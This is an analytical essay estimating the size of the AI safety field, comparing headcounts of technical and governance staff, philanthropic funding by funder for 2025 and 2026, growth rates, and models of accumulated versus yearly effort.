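Evaluations can be both technical and governance work. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon requires technical skill, but the purpose may be to tell a government or company whether the model is safe to release. Security can also be both, because preventing the theft of a model helps to enforce rules about who can use it. Companies would do much of this security work anyway to protect a valuable product. Fieldbuilders, who run training programmes and shared offices, support both technical and governance researchers without necessarily doing research themselves.

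The largest group works inside the AI companies. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff do "iterative alignment", repeatedly adjusting models to bring their outputs closer to what developers want. Most are on the post-training teams that turn a raw model into a product. Their work counts as direct effort if these methods will also work on much more powerful systems, but as indirect at most if they only make current products behave better. The companies' dedicated safety teams are much smaller, making up less than 5% of the staff at each of the five large companies that Arb Research compared.

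These decisions can change whether technical or non-technical work looks more neglected. The table starts from a 2025 headcount of 620 technical and 489 non-technical FTE and changes one decision at a time.

| Decision | Technical FTE | Non-technical FTE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classification | 620 | 489 | 1.3 |
| Move evaluation organisations to governance | 520 | 589 | 0.9 |
| Move AI security organisations to governance | 599 | 510 | 1.2 |
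| Leave out fieldbuilders | 572 | 489 | 1.2 |
| Add 500 post-training staff | 1,120 | 489 | 2.3 |

Moving three evaluation organisations, with 100 staff between them, from technical work to governance makes technical work the smaller side. Adding the post-training staff makes technical work more than twice as large as governance, though this slightly overstates the difference because the original headcount already included some company researchers. Security organisations and fieldbuilders make little difference because the headcount includes so few of them. A count that included all the security staff at AI companies could look quite different.

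### Neglected solutions

The boundary could also be drawn more narrowly, around a solution instead of a problem. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests asking how many people or dollars go to a particular solution, since much of the money spent on a problem may be spent badly. The world spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, for example, but only a small fraction of this on ways to feed people if a war blocked out the sun. Mass immunisation, 80,000 Hours' standard example of something that is not neglected, is also a solution.

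According to the post, this makes the ITN framework harder to use because there are more solutions than problems, nobody can list the solutions not yet thought of, and neglectedness no longer fits neatly with scale and tractability. People can also easily misjudge which solutions are neglected. The post gives rainforest preservation as an example of a neglected solution to climate change, but a commenter replied that natural solutions are among the best-funded parts of climate philanthropy.

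Another commenter, who works in biotechnology, warned that an empty niche in a crowded field may be empty for a good reason. They were applying to a startup that detects molecules with an unusual technology. The startup had almost no competitors among companies using that technology, but a huge number among all those selling tests for the same purpose.

A safety researcher could make the same mistake. Arb Research estimates that 10–50 FTE work on detecting lies by AI models and 10–100 on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Either could catch a deceptive model, so a shortage of people in one might not matter much if the other works. A commenter on Leech's post pointed out that a neglected area is a serious problem only when nothing can substitute for it. The commenter thought alignment and robustness were probably both necessary, in which case progress on one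 would not make up for neglect of the other.

Solutions also go in and out of favour too quickly to be the basis of a long career plan. In the comments on *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, someone from 80,000 Hours argued that a problem is a cluster of solutions that need similar knowledge and connections. It can make sense to plan to work on a problem in 10 or 20 years, but the best solutions to it will probably have changed by then. This has already happened in interpretability. Arb Research estimates that 50–100 FTE work on sparse coding, which tries to break a model's internal activity into concepts people can understand. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from its main tool for this, the sparse autoencoder, and made research on it a lower priority. A student who had chosen a doctorate on sparse autoencoders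 a year earlier would still have had most of it left to do.

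## Counting people

Nearly everyone who has tried to count the people working on AI safety has listed the organisations in the field, guessed how many full-time-equivalent staff each one has, and added up the guesses. The totals have grown from about 50 technical researchers in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, plus roughly 500 people in governance and other non-technical work. Some of that growth is real, but some comes from longer lists of organisations and looser definitions.

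### The counts of 2022 and 2023

In 2022 Stephen McAleese counted about 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents (FTE) working to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. The count therefore left out work on subjects such as biased algorithms and the safety of self-driving cars. McAleese looked at staff pages and lists of publications and asked some employees.

Readers objected mostly to the non-technical half. One thought that about 55 was more accurate than McAleese's first figure of 93, because university centres employ many people who study other things. McAleese then cut the estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute at Cambridge, from 10 FTE to 4, and removed two organisations that seemed to have no full-time researchers.

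In January 2023, Hilton estimated for 80,000 Hours that 400 FTE were working on reducing AI risk, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of these people did technical research. Hilton left out people still training for the work, engineers whose systems safety researchers happened to use, and all indirect effort. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* explains that the figure combines three estimates. One used AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, another adapted Leech's estimate, including academics, and the third adapted McAleese's list.

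| Starting point | Technical FTE (90% interval) | Governance FTE (90% interval) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 1.3 |
| Leech | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 5.8 |
| McAleese | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 3.3 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | 2.9 |

The "three quarters" figure is therefore an average of three quite different estimates. Technical researchers outnumbered governance staff by almost six to one when some academics were included, but by only 1.3 to one in the AI Watch data.

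Hilton also estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, such as operations, but this estimate was very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357.

The whole exercise took about two days, compared with three or four hours for the previous figure of 300. Hilton doubted that more work would change anyone's decision. That doubt is reasonable for someone comparing AI risk with global health, since going from 300 to 400 lowers the score on 80,000 Hours' scale by only 0.25 points, but someone choosing between technical and governance work needs more precision.

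### The 2025 count

McAleese repeated the exercise in September 2025 in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), the most detailed headcount of the field and the source of many later figures. McAleese searched the web for organisations, partly with Google's Gemini Deep Research tool, and received more data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. For each organisation, McAleese checked its website and LinkedIn, looked at what its staff had produced, and made "an intuitive guess" at its headcount. For many non-technical organisations, McAleese also had to guess what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

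Copies of the post give slightly different totals. The first version had 620 active technical FTE and 489 non-technical, a ratio of 1.27 to 1. A reader noticed that it had two rows for Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, one with 10 FTE and the other with 40. McAleese merged them into one row with 30. The corrected version has 604 active technical FTE. Its text gives 500 non-technical FTE, but its non-technical table still adds up to 489, so the ratio is either 1.21 or 1.24.

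The scope is wider than in 2022, and neither the technical nor the non-technical list is limited to catastrophic risk. McAleese told a reader that the technical list covers misuse as well as misalignment, and includes research on robustness and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training). The non-technical list includes forecasters, campaigners and the staff of a grantmaker.

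### How fast the field is growing

McAleese fitted curves to the number of organisations and staff in each year from 2010 to 2025. On the technical side, an exponential curve fitted best, with organisations growing by 24% a year and full-time-equivalent staff by 21%. On the non-technical side, a straight line fitted well, and McAleese put growth at about 30% a year. But linear growth has no constant percentage rate, since a field that adds 40 people every year grows by 40% when it has 100 people and by 8% when it has 500.

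A bigger problem is that McAleese had no staff figures for past years. The model gives each organisation its 2025 size in every year since it opened, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. One reader remembered at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015, whereas the model has about 50. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. The curves show when organisations opened but miss any later hiring, which probably makes growth look too slow.

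The table below compares the fitted curves with two other calculations of growth since 2022, both from McAleese's figures. The first uses the same assumption of constant size, and the second uses the change between McAleese's two counts.

| Method | Technical FTE, growth per year | Non-technical FTE, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted curves, 2010–2025 | 21% | about 30% |
| 2025 table with constant sizes, 2022–2025 | 16% | 18% |
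| 2022 count compared with 2025 count | 26% | 71% |

The technical estimates are fairly close together, but the non-technical ones differ by a factor of four. Organisations founded in 2023 or later account for 195 of the 489 non-technical FTE in the table. The other 294 are at organisations that already existed in 2022, when McAleese counted 100 people. Some of these organisations have certainly hired, but the Leverhulme Centre's rise from 4 FTE to 25 looks more like a change in who was counted than a sixfold expansion. In technical research, the older organisations have 361 FTE, compared with 300 in 2022, and ordinary hiring could explain that increase.

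The number of researchers who tag themselves "AI governance" on Google Scholar rose from 45 to more than 300 over the same three years. This is good evidence that interest in the subject has grown, but anyone can add the tag, including people who study copyright or hiring algorithms.

Research and engineering hiring across the AI sector has grown by 23% a year since 2022, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026), and OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year. Technical safety research has therefore grown at roughly the same rate as the sector, but much more slowly than OpenAI.

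If the field has kept growing at the rates from McAleese's curves, it had about 770 technical and 690 non-technical FTE by December 2026, though it could have grown faster. Organizers of research fellowships expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, more than three times the number of technical researchers in McAleese's table. Under Hilton's rules, these trainees don't count until they start doing the work, and many will compete for the same jobs. Senior researchers who could supervise them are scarce.

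### Who the table includes

Four organisations account for 29% of the FTE on the non-technical list: the European AI Office (50), the Centre for the Governance of AI (40), the Leverhulme Centre (25) and the UK AI Security Institute (25). A bad guess about any one of them therefore affects the total more than missing several small charities.

A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre told McAleese that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the most advanced AI. The rest covers a broad range of topics in ethics, governance and the humanities. The researcher expected the same to be true of other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has 15 FTE in the table. Counting only a quarter of the staff at these two institutes removes 30 FTE and raises the ratio of technical to non-technical staff from 1.24 to 1.32. McAleese accepted that some of these figures might be too high.

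The UK AI Security Institute appears in both lists, with 50 technical FTE and 25 non-technical. This isn't double counting, since the institute both tests models and advises on policy. Its 50 technical FTE make it the largest employer in the technical list, ahead of Anthropic. The European AI Office's 50 FTE are harder to justify, because the office enforces the EU's AI Act, much of which has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

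The company figures are the strangest on the technical side. McAleese gives Anthropic 40 FTE, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. By this count Google DeepMind has one fewer safety researcher than METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one more than the interpretability startup Goodfire. The table also assigns each organisation to a single category, so all 40 of Anthropic's FTE count as interpretability researchers, even though the company also tests its models for behaviour such as blackmail.

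McAleese got the company figures by reading research agendas and publications and counting teams that worked full-time on safety or interpretability. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* acknowledges that this could miss many staff who work on safety only some of the time. The non-technical table also omits Anthropic, although it lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind at 10 FTE each.

### Who it leaves out

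An academic who does technical safety research complained that McAleese had counted "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". A professor and five doctoral students might spend all their time on alignment in a group without "safety" in its name. Many universities also have "responsible AI" programmes, which may or may not belong in the count. McAleese agreed that the total was a proxy for the size of the field and considered adding an "other" category.

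The same academic recommended looking through Chinese research institutes. Only about 45 FTE in the two tables, or 4% of the total, are at organisations based in China. Ten of these are in one research group at Peking University, and the other 35 are in non-technical work.

Silva found 1,282 safety papers for 2025, which suggests that McAleese's count misses many researchers. If McAleese's 604 technical FTE had written all of these papers, they would have averaged more than two accepted papers each that year, even if each paper had only one author. Machine learning papers usually have several authors, and many people in the table don't publish at conferences. Much of this research must therefore come from academics and company staff whom McAleese did not count, though many of them probably spend only part of their time on it.

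Another reader tried to estimate the size of the undercount. McAleese's 2025 data show more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, whereas the 2022 version showed fewer than 50. The reader argued that if each new version adds people who had already been in the field for years, the true current figure might be 50–100% higher than the estimate, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTE in 2025. But much of the revision comes from a change in how McAleese modelled growth. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation grew steadily from one person, and in 2025 that it had always been its current size. This change would raise the figure for 2016 even if the list of organisations had stayed the same.

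### Safety staff at the companies

A more recent count covers only companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made what she called a rough estimate of safety staffing at the leading developers in March 2026. Her total was about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three.

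McAleese's table has 85 technical FTE at the same companies. Olson's figure for OpenAI is 13 times McAleese's, which accounts for almost two thirds of the difference. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, Olson has about 170 people and McAleese has 70. A few months of hiring can't explain gaps of this size, so Olson and McAleese must have counted different things. It is unclear what Olson counted as a safety role. He could have included policy staff and people who deal with spam and abuse as well as alignment researchers.

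In August 2024 a member of Google DeepMind's safety team said that anywhere from 30 to 50 people was a defensible count for its alignment and frontier safety teams, depending on where one drew the boundaries. This excluded people working on the safety of current products and on adversarial robustness. The teams had grown by 37% so far that year, so McAleese's figure of 30 was probably too low by September 2025.

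Counting that team has since become less informative. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that most of Google's frontier safety work used to happen within their team but now involves many teams across the company. Their team has also begun working closely with the developers of Gemini, Google's main AI model, to get safety improvements into the product. A Gemini engineer on such a project might spend half the year on useful alignment work and never appear in a count of safety researchers.

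The definition hardly affects the count at xAI, because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

### Two recounts

The simpler recount leaves out government staff. Some donors would want this because they can't fund a government agency, though a jobseeker could still join one. It removes 51 technical FTE, 50 at the UK AI Security Institute and one at ARIA, a British government research funder. It also removes 85 non-technical FTE at the European AI Office, the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The ratio of technical to non-technical staff rises from 1.24 to 1.37.

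The other recount replaces McAleese's company figures with Olson's. This removes the 20 non-technical FTE that McAleese counted at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If all 373 people Olson counted do technical work, the technical total rises to 892 and the ratio to 1.82. If half of them work on policy or other non-technical matters, the technical and non-technical totals are almost equal.

| Count | Technical FTE | Non-technical FTE | Ratio |
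|---|---|---|---|
| First version of the table | 620 | 489 | 1.27 |
| Corrected table | 604 | 489 | 1.24 |
| Without government staff | 553 | 404 | 1.37 |
| Olson's company figures, all technical | 892 | 489 | 1.82 |
| Olson's company figures, half technical | 706 | 655 | 1.08 |
| Olson's figures, all technical, and no government staff | 841 | 404 | 2.08 |

Technical work still has more people than governance in every row, but the lead is narrow in some, and moving the evaluation organisations to governance was enough to reverse it in the original table. The size of the lead depends mainly on what work a few hundred people at three companies do. A breakdown of safety staff by role, which only the companies could provide, would improve the count more than another search for small nonprofits.

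## Counting money spent each year

Philanthropists gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are the sums of the funders' amounts in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking or offering grants, as it stood on 1 November 2026. The 2026 total includes forecasts and multi-year grants, so actual spending that year is probably closer to $1.2 billion.

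### How the total grew

Wiblin estimated 2017 spending at $9 million, for a field of fewer than 100 people. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, gave $33 million that year across all its causes, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, was giving $5–6 million a year. These add up to about $85 million, which counts a little money twice because Open Philanthropy also donated to the Long-Term Future Fund.

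Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has since committed far more than the others. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

These figures cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", which is much broader than technical research. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives separate totals for technical AI safety, and the organisation's public list of grants yields another set of figures.

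| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46M | $157M | – |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168M | $351M | over $1B expected |
| Public list, Navigating Transformative AI Fund | – | $324M | $241M so far |
| Public list, with the GCR Opportunities Fund added | – | $409M | $287M so far |

The second fund on the public list covers global catastrophic risks (GCR) in general. Manifund uses the $409 million figure for 2025. The figure for Coefficient Giving's spending on technical research that year is $157 million, which is 62% lower.

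It is unclear whether the $351 million includes governance work. Coefficient Giving doesn't name governance among the three kinds of work, and *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) describes the AI governance and policy team separately from the technical team. But Coefficient Giving's examples of its growth include a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and Berger had presented Epoch as a grantee of the governance team.

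Coefficient Giving does not appear to publish a total for governance, but its grant list suggests a rough upper limit. If all $157 million of technical grants came from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, at most $167 million is left for governance and everything else the fund supports. The list is incomplete because, as Berger explains, it generally omits grants that Coefficient Giving advised other donors to make. Across all causes, other donors provided about 15% of the money Coefficient Giving raised or directed in 2024, and over $200 million in 2025.

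### Adding up the funders

The table shows Manifund's figures for each funder and where the 2026 figure comes from.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit, all causes |
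| Astralis Foundation | – | $100M | Its own forecast |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Grants recommended in its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Extrapolation from ten months |
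| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | $10M | One year's share of a longer pledge |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Extrapolation from ten months |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1M | $4M | Money left by the Long-Term Future Fund |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M | |

Several of the forecasts could easily be too high. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, directed over $75 million in 2025 across all its causes and says only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger". Astralis had raised or directed just over $60 million by August. Manifund's own grant database, Trace, lists an estimate of $25 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund, not $40 million. Using these lower figures reduces the 2026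 total by $300 million, to about $1.55 billion.

Multi-year grants cause a bigger distortion. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies AI control. The $68 million for Epoch AI covers three years. The three grants come to about $300 million, but the grantees will spend much of it after 2026. By contrast, Manifund counts only one year's share of the €50 million that the investor Jan Beckers pledged to the GTR fund over three to seven years, so the total mixes two ways of counting.

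Commitments are growing so quickly that they far exceed spending in the same year, so an estimate of the field's yearly spending should spread each grant over its lifetime. As a rough illustration, if Coefficient Giving's grantees spend half of each year's commitments in the same year and half in the next, they spent about $260 million in 2025 and would spend about $680 million in 2026, compared with commitments of $351 million and $1 billion. Adding the lower forecasts for other funders gives a total of about $1.2 billion for 2026. The same method gives about $420 million for 2025.

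Double counting matters less. BlueDot, a training organisation that also makes grants, receives money from Coefficient Giving, so its $11 million may already be in Coefficient's total. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.8 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, also funds $29 million of SFF's main round and was expected to put about $5 million into Lightcone's first round. Even if the table counts all these sums twice, its total is only about $50 million, or 3%, too high.

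Adding up announcements from grantees as well would make the problem worse. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, for example, names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the research organisation's supporters, and all three have their own rows in the table.

Other errors make the total too low. Manifund found that the Resolution and Redwood grants were missing from Coefficient Giving's public list, which showed only $287 million for 2026 even though the organisation was on course to commit over $1 billion. The published records also change. The 2025 total for the GCR Opportunities Fund fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, probably because staff had changed the dates or categories of some grants. The table omits some smaller funders, such as the Future of Life Institute, which listed $7 million in grants for 2025.

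Some of the money in the table doesn't go to AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classified the 89 organisations that SFF supported that year from their websites, and estimated that $29 million of the $34 million went to work on AI. Macroscopic's $100 million for 2026 is an upper limit that also covers animal welfare.

### Technical and governance money

Public grant lists do not show whether technical or governance work gets more money. For 2025, the clearly technical grants are Coefficient Giving's $157 million and Schmidt Sciences' $10 million. The best candidate for governance spending is Macroscopic's $30 million, since governance is its only named AI programme, though it also funds other causes. The remaining $369 million, or 65% of the total, could have gone to either kind of work, to fieldbuilding or to something else. Governance would have matched technical work if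 it had received 37% of this remainder and technical work had received none.

Whether technical work or governance has more funding in 2026 depends on how multi-year grants are counted. Resolution, Redwood, Schmidt Sciences and a $10 million grant for a new institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety add up to $260 million of technical funding. Astralis, which supports governance and international cooperation as well as some broader safety work, and Macroscopic add up to as much as $200 million of governance funding. But if Resolution spends its grant over four years and Redwood spends its grant over two, the technical figure falls to $105 million and governance is ahead. Neither Astralis nor Macroscopic publishes enough detail to adjust their grants in the same way. These sums also cover only a quarter of the money in the table, so neither result is strong evidence about the whole field.

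Classifying every grant would help, and Manifund has built most of what that would require. Manifund's *Trace* tracked $2.8 billion in AI safety funding when *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August 2026, and $3.5 billion by November. But Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that they may be wrong. Some funders' totals are guesses, with few individual grants recorded. Itemised grants make up only 9% of the estimated total for the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Anyone sorting these records into technical and governance work would have to check the largest grants by hand, since one mistake about Resolution would matter more than hundreds about small projects.

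Governance funding grew from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*. The 2023 figure is about a fifth of the $85 million from the three main funders that year, although the two figures come from different data. Individual governance grants can still be small compared with the largest technical ones. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, lists two grants totalling about $3 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Resolution grant is more than 50 times that total, though it has to pay for a new organisation and its computing.

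Coefficient Giving is now building up its policy work. It announced its first head of public policy in July 2026 (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*). According to its job listing *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, each new AI policy grantmaker will probably allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. Four grantmakers at $30 million each would direct $120 million a year, more than Astralis expects to raise or direct in 2026.

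The total also depends on which work counts as part of the field. Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations, plans to spend more than $500 million over five years on AI's effects on democracy, work, education, the arts and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*. Much of this work concerns how society should govern AI but has little to do with catastrophic risk. Counting all of it would add $100 million a year, mostly to governance spending.

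### Companies and governments

AI companies don't appear in the funder table and publish little about what they spend on safety, but staff numbers allow a rough estimate. Olson counted about 373 safety staff at four leading companies. If each costs between $600,000 and $2 million a year including overheads, the companies spend between about $220 million and $750 million. A cost of $2 million each is possible because, as Coefficient Giving points out, people in these jobs can earn millions of dollars a year. McAleese counted only 85 technical staff at the same companies, which would reduce the lower estimate to about $50 million. These estimates exclude computing power, which could be a large extra cost.

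If Olson's staff all do technical work, including them makes technical work look much better funded than governance. If they are counted at $600,000 each, governance would need to receive nearly all of the unclassified $369 million to match technical work in 2025. At $2 million each, even the full amount would not be enough. But if half of the staff do policy or other non-technical work, including them adds the same amount to both sides and leaves the gap unchanged.

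The companies give relatively little to outside researchers. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million, set up in late 2023 with money from AI developers and philanthropists. Manifund thinks the fund is winding down. But in October 2026, Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, though researchers can't use it to pay salaries.

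Government research money also goes mostly to technical work. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, though $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million, but its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, so adding all of it to the other figures would count some money twice. The US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run the AI Forge programme, which offers universities about $1.5 million per award for a year's work on interpretability, control and related topics.

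These sums are small next to Coefficient Giving's. Governments also pay for regulators, though, and counting those budgets would add to the governance side.

### Scoring the field

On 80,000 Hours' scale, where a higher score means a more neglected problem, money and people now give quite different results.

| Measure | Amount | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Money, 2017 | $9 million | 8.1 |
| Money, three main funders, 2023 | $85 million | 6.1 |
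| Money, funder table, 2025 | $566 million | 4.5 |
| The same, with $220–750 million for company staff | $0.8–1.3 billion | 3.8–4.2 |
| Money, funder table, 2026 | $1.85 billion | 3.5 |
| Money, 2026, after the corrections above | $1.2 billion | 3.8 |
| People, 2025 | 1,093 FTE | 5.9 |
| People, December 2026, if growth continued | about 1,460 FTE | 5.7 |

The corrections to the 2026 total change the score by only 0.3 points, so bad forecasts alone can't explain the gap between money and people. There was no gap in 2017, when Wiblin's $9 million for fewer than 100 people worked out at around $90,000 each, close to the $100,000 per worker that 80,000 Hours' table assumes. The 2025 totals work out at about $520,000 per FTE.

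That figure is still too low for the people philanthropists support, because McAleese's count includes 246 FTE employed by companies and governments. Philanthropists gave about $670,000 for each remaining FTE.

This is partly because safety work has become more expensive. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to spend more on computing and to raise salaries to compete for staff. A researcher who needs $300,000 worth of computing a year adds one person to a headcount but several people's worth of spending.

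The two counts also cover different things. Some of the money pays for trainees, academics and other people missing from McAleese's list, and some pays for biosecurity or other causes. The spending totals include money as soon as funders promise it, but researchers are counted only once someone has hired them.

80,000 Hours' rule of using the lowest score gives 3.5 for 2026, which is more relevant to a donor than to a jobseeker. Between 2025 and 2026, funding rose by a factor of 3.3 according to Manifund's figures, while the number of staff probably rose by about a third. In the square-root model of funding and talent, the value of an extra dollar therefore fell by almost 70% and the value of an extra worker by about 25%. This overstates the fall for money to the extent that grantees haven't yet spent it.

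### Too few people to give the money away

Funders increasingly describe a shortage of people as the limit. Coefficient Giving wrote in its March 2026 letter that by early 2025 the main constraints on technical safety had become funding and talent, rather than a lack of useful research ideas. By September 2026, it said that its own staff's time was the main thing keeping it from having more impact.

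Only 43 of its grant staff work on AI teams, according to Manifund, so $1 billion a year is about $23 million per person. The whole funder table lists about 140 FTE, including people in operations and communications.

Coefficient Giving has responded by making larger grants with fewer checks. A typical grant now needs approval from one person besides the main investigator, and it approved the grant for the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. More than half of its catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million date from 2026. This approach moves money quickly to organisations that can absorb it but doesn't help with small projects, which can take as much of a grantmaker's time as large ones. By November, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9 million in total, less than 6% of what Resolution received in a single grant.

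*We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that the shortage of grantmakers is worst for these small grants. Grantmaking.ai's first round attracted 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 received a total of $1 million, so in this case money seems to have been scarcer than good proposals. People applying for $30,000 would have little reason to believe that the field has more money than it can use.

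Part-time evaluators can relieve some of the shortage. SFF used 12 of them in 2026 and recommended $63 million in its main round, more than the $14–28 million it had estimated. Lightcone Commons has 15 evaluators and now expects to give about $45 million in its first round, up from an earlier estimate of $15–25 million. But SFF's chief executive admitted that its process had caused confusion and delays, and some applications that evaluators recommended did not go forward.

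A field can be short of money as well as grantmakers. In the same March letter, Coefficient Giving wrote that funding still fell well short of the opportunities across its focus areas, and that creating a new organisation takes far more of a grantmaker's time per dollar than renewing an old grant. Much of the scarce work is therefore finding founders and helping them start, and more money can't quickly replace the people who do this. Donors who can find and judge small projects themselves supply some of this missing labour along with their money, while giving to a large funder adds to what its staff must allocate.

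## Yearly effort or accumulated effort

Headcounts and annual grant totals measure a flow, the resources a field uses in a given period. The stock is the accumulated past effort that is still useful. The 620 technical FTE in McAleese's first table for 2025 do 620 person-years of work in a year, but they can build on several thousand person-years of earlier work. Anyone applying the 1/R rule has to decide whether R is the flow or the stock.

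80,000 Hours uses yearly effort, since it scores problems by annual spending and current staff. But it explains diminishing returns by saying that people take the best opportunities first. An opportunity that someone took in 2016 is gone, like one that someone took last year, so this reasoning supports using accumulated effort.

The stock makes most sense for what Cotton-Barratt calls one-off problems. Answering a research question for the first time can be extremely hard, while answering it again is trivial. He thinks that lobbying for a systemic change might also be a problem of this kind. Suppose researchers have put z units of work into such a problem without solving it. They are sure that it will take no more than y units, and each doubling between z and y is equally likely to bring the answer. The chance that the next unit of work solves the problem is then

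1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z))

If z is 3,250 person-years and y is 100 times z, the chance is about 1 in 15,000. Using the annual figure of 620 for z, with the same ratio, would give 1 in 2,900 and overstate the value of the next person-year by a factor of five.

People have to do other work again each year. A regulator consulting on draft rules needs answers about those rules, and answers about last year's rules don't help much. When a company releases a new model, testers have to run their tests again. If ten groups are already testing it, an eleventh probably adds little, however many groups tested the previous model. For this kind of work, R should be the flow.

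Most jobs involve both. A tester might write a set of tests once and run it on every new model for several years. An adviser who answers a consultation learns how the regulator works and still knows this when the next consultation opens.

The choice also affects how AI safety compares with older fields. A hypothetical field that has had 620 staff for 30 years would have the same flow as technical AI safety. If none of its work had lost its value, its stock would be 18,600 person-years, almost six times that of technical AI safety. The two fields would look equally neglected by headcount, even though people would have had far longer to find the easy gains in the older one.

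### A model with decay

Suppose the flow F has grown at a continuous rate g, so that t years ago it was F·e^(−gt). Past work loses value at a continuous rate d, so a fraction e^(−dt) of the work from t years ago is still useful. Adding up all the past years gives

useful stock = ∫₀^∞ F·e^(−(g+d)t) dt = F ÷ (g + d)

Cotton-Barratt derived the version without decay, in which the stock of accumulated effort equals the yearly flow divided by the growth rate. When decay is very fast, the growth rate hardly matters and the stock is almost proportional to the flow. Counting only the flow is therefore the extreme case in which past work is worth nothing.

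McAleese's fitted growth rates are 21% a year for technical work and about 30% for non-technical work, or 0.191 and 0.262 as continuous rates. If the 489 non-technical FTE count as governance work and older work is not discounted, accumulated effort is about 3,250 person-years for technical work and 1,860 for governance. The ratio of technical to governance work is 1.27 for yearly effort but 1.75 for accumulated effort, because governance work has grown faster and so has less past work relative to its current size.

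Decay can widen this gap or reverse it. The rates in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Technical decay per year | Governance decay per year | Technical stock | Governance stock | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3,250 | 1,860 | 1.75 |
| 20% | 20% | 1,590 | 1,060 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 40% | 2,130 | 740 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 0% | 900 | 1,860 | 0.5 |

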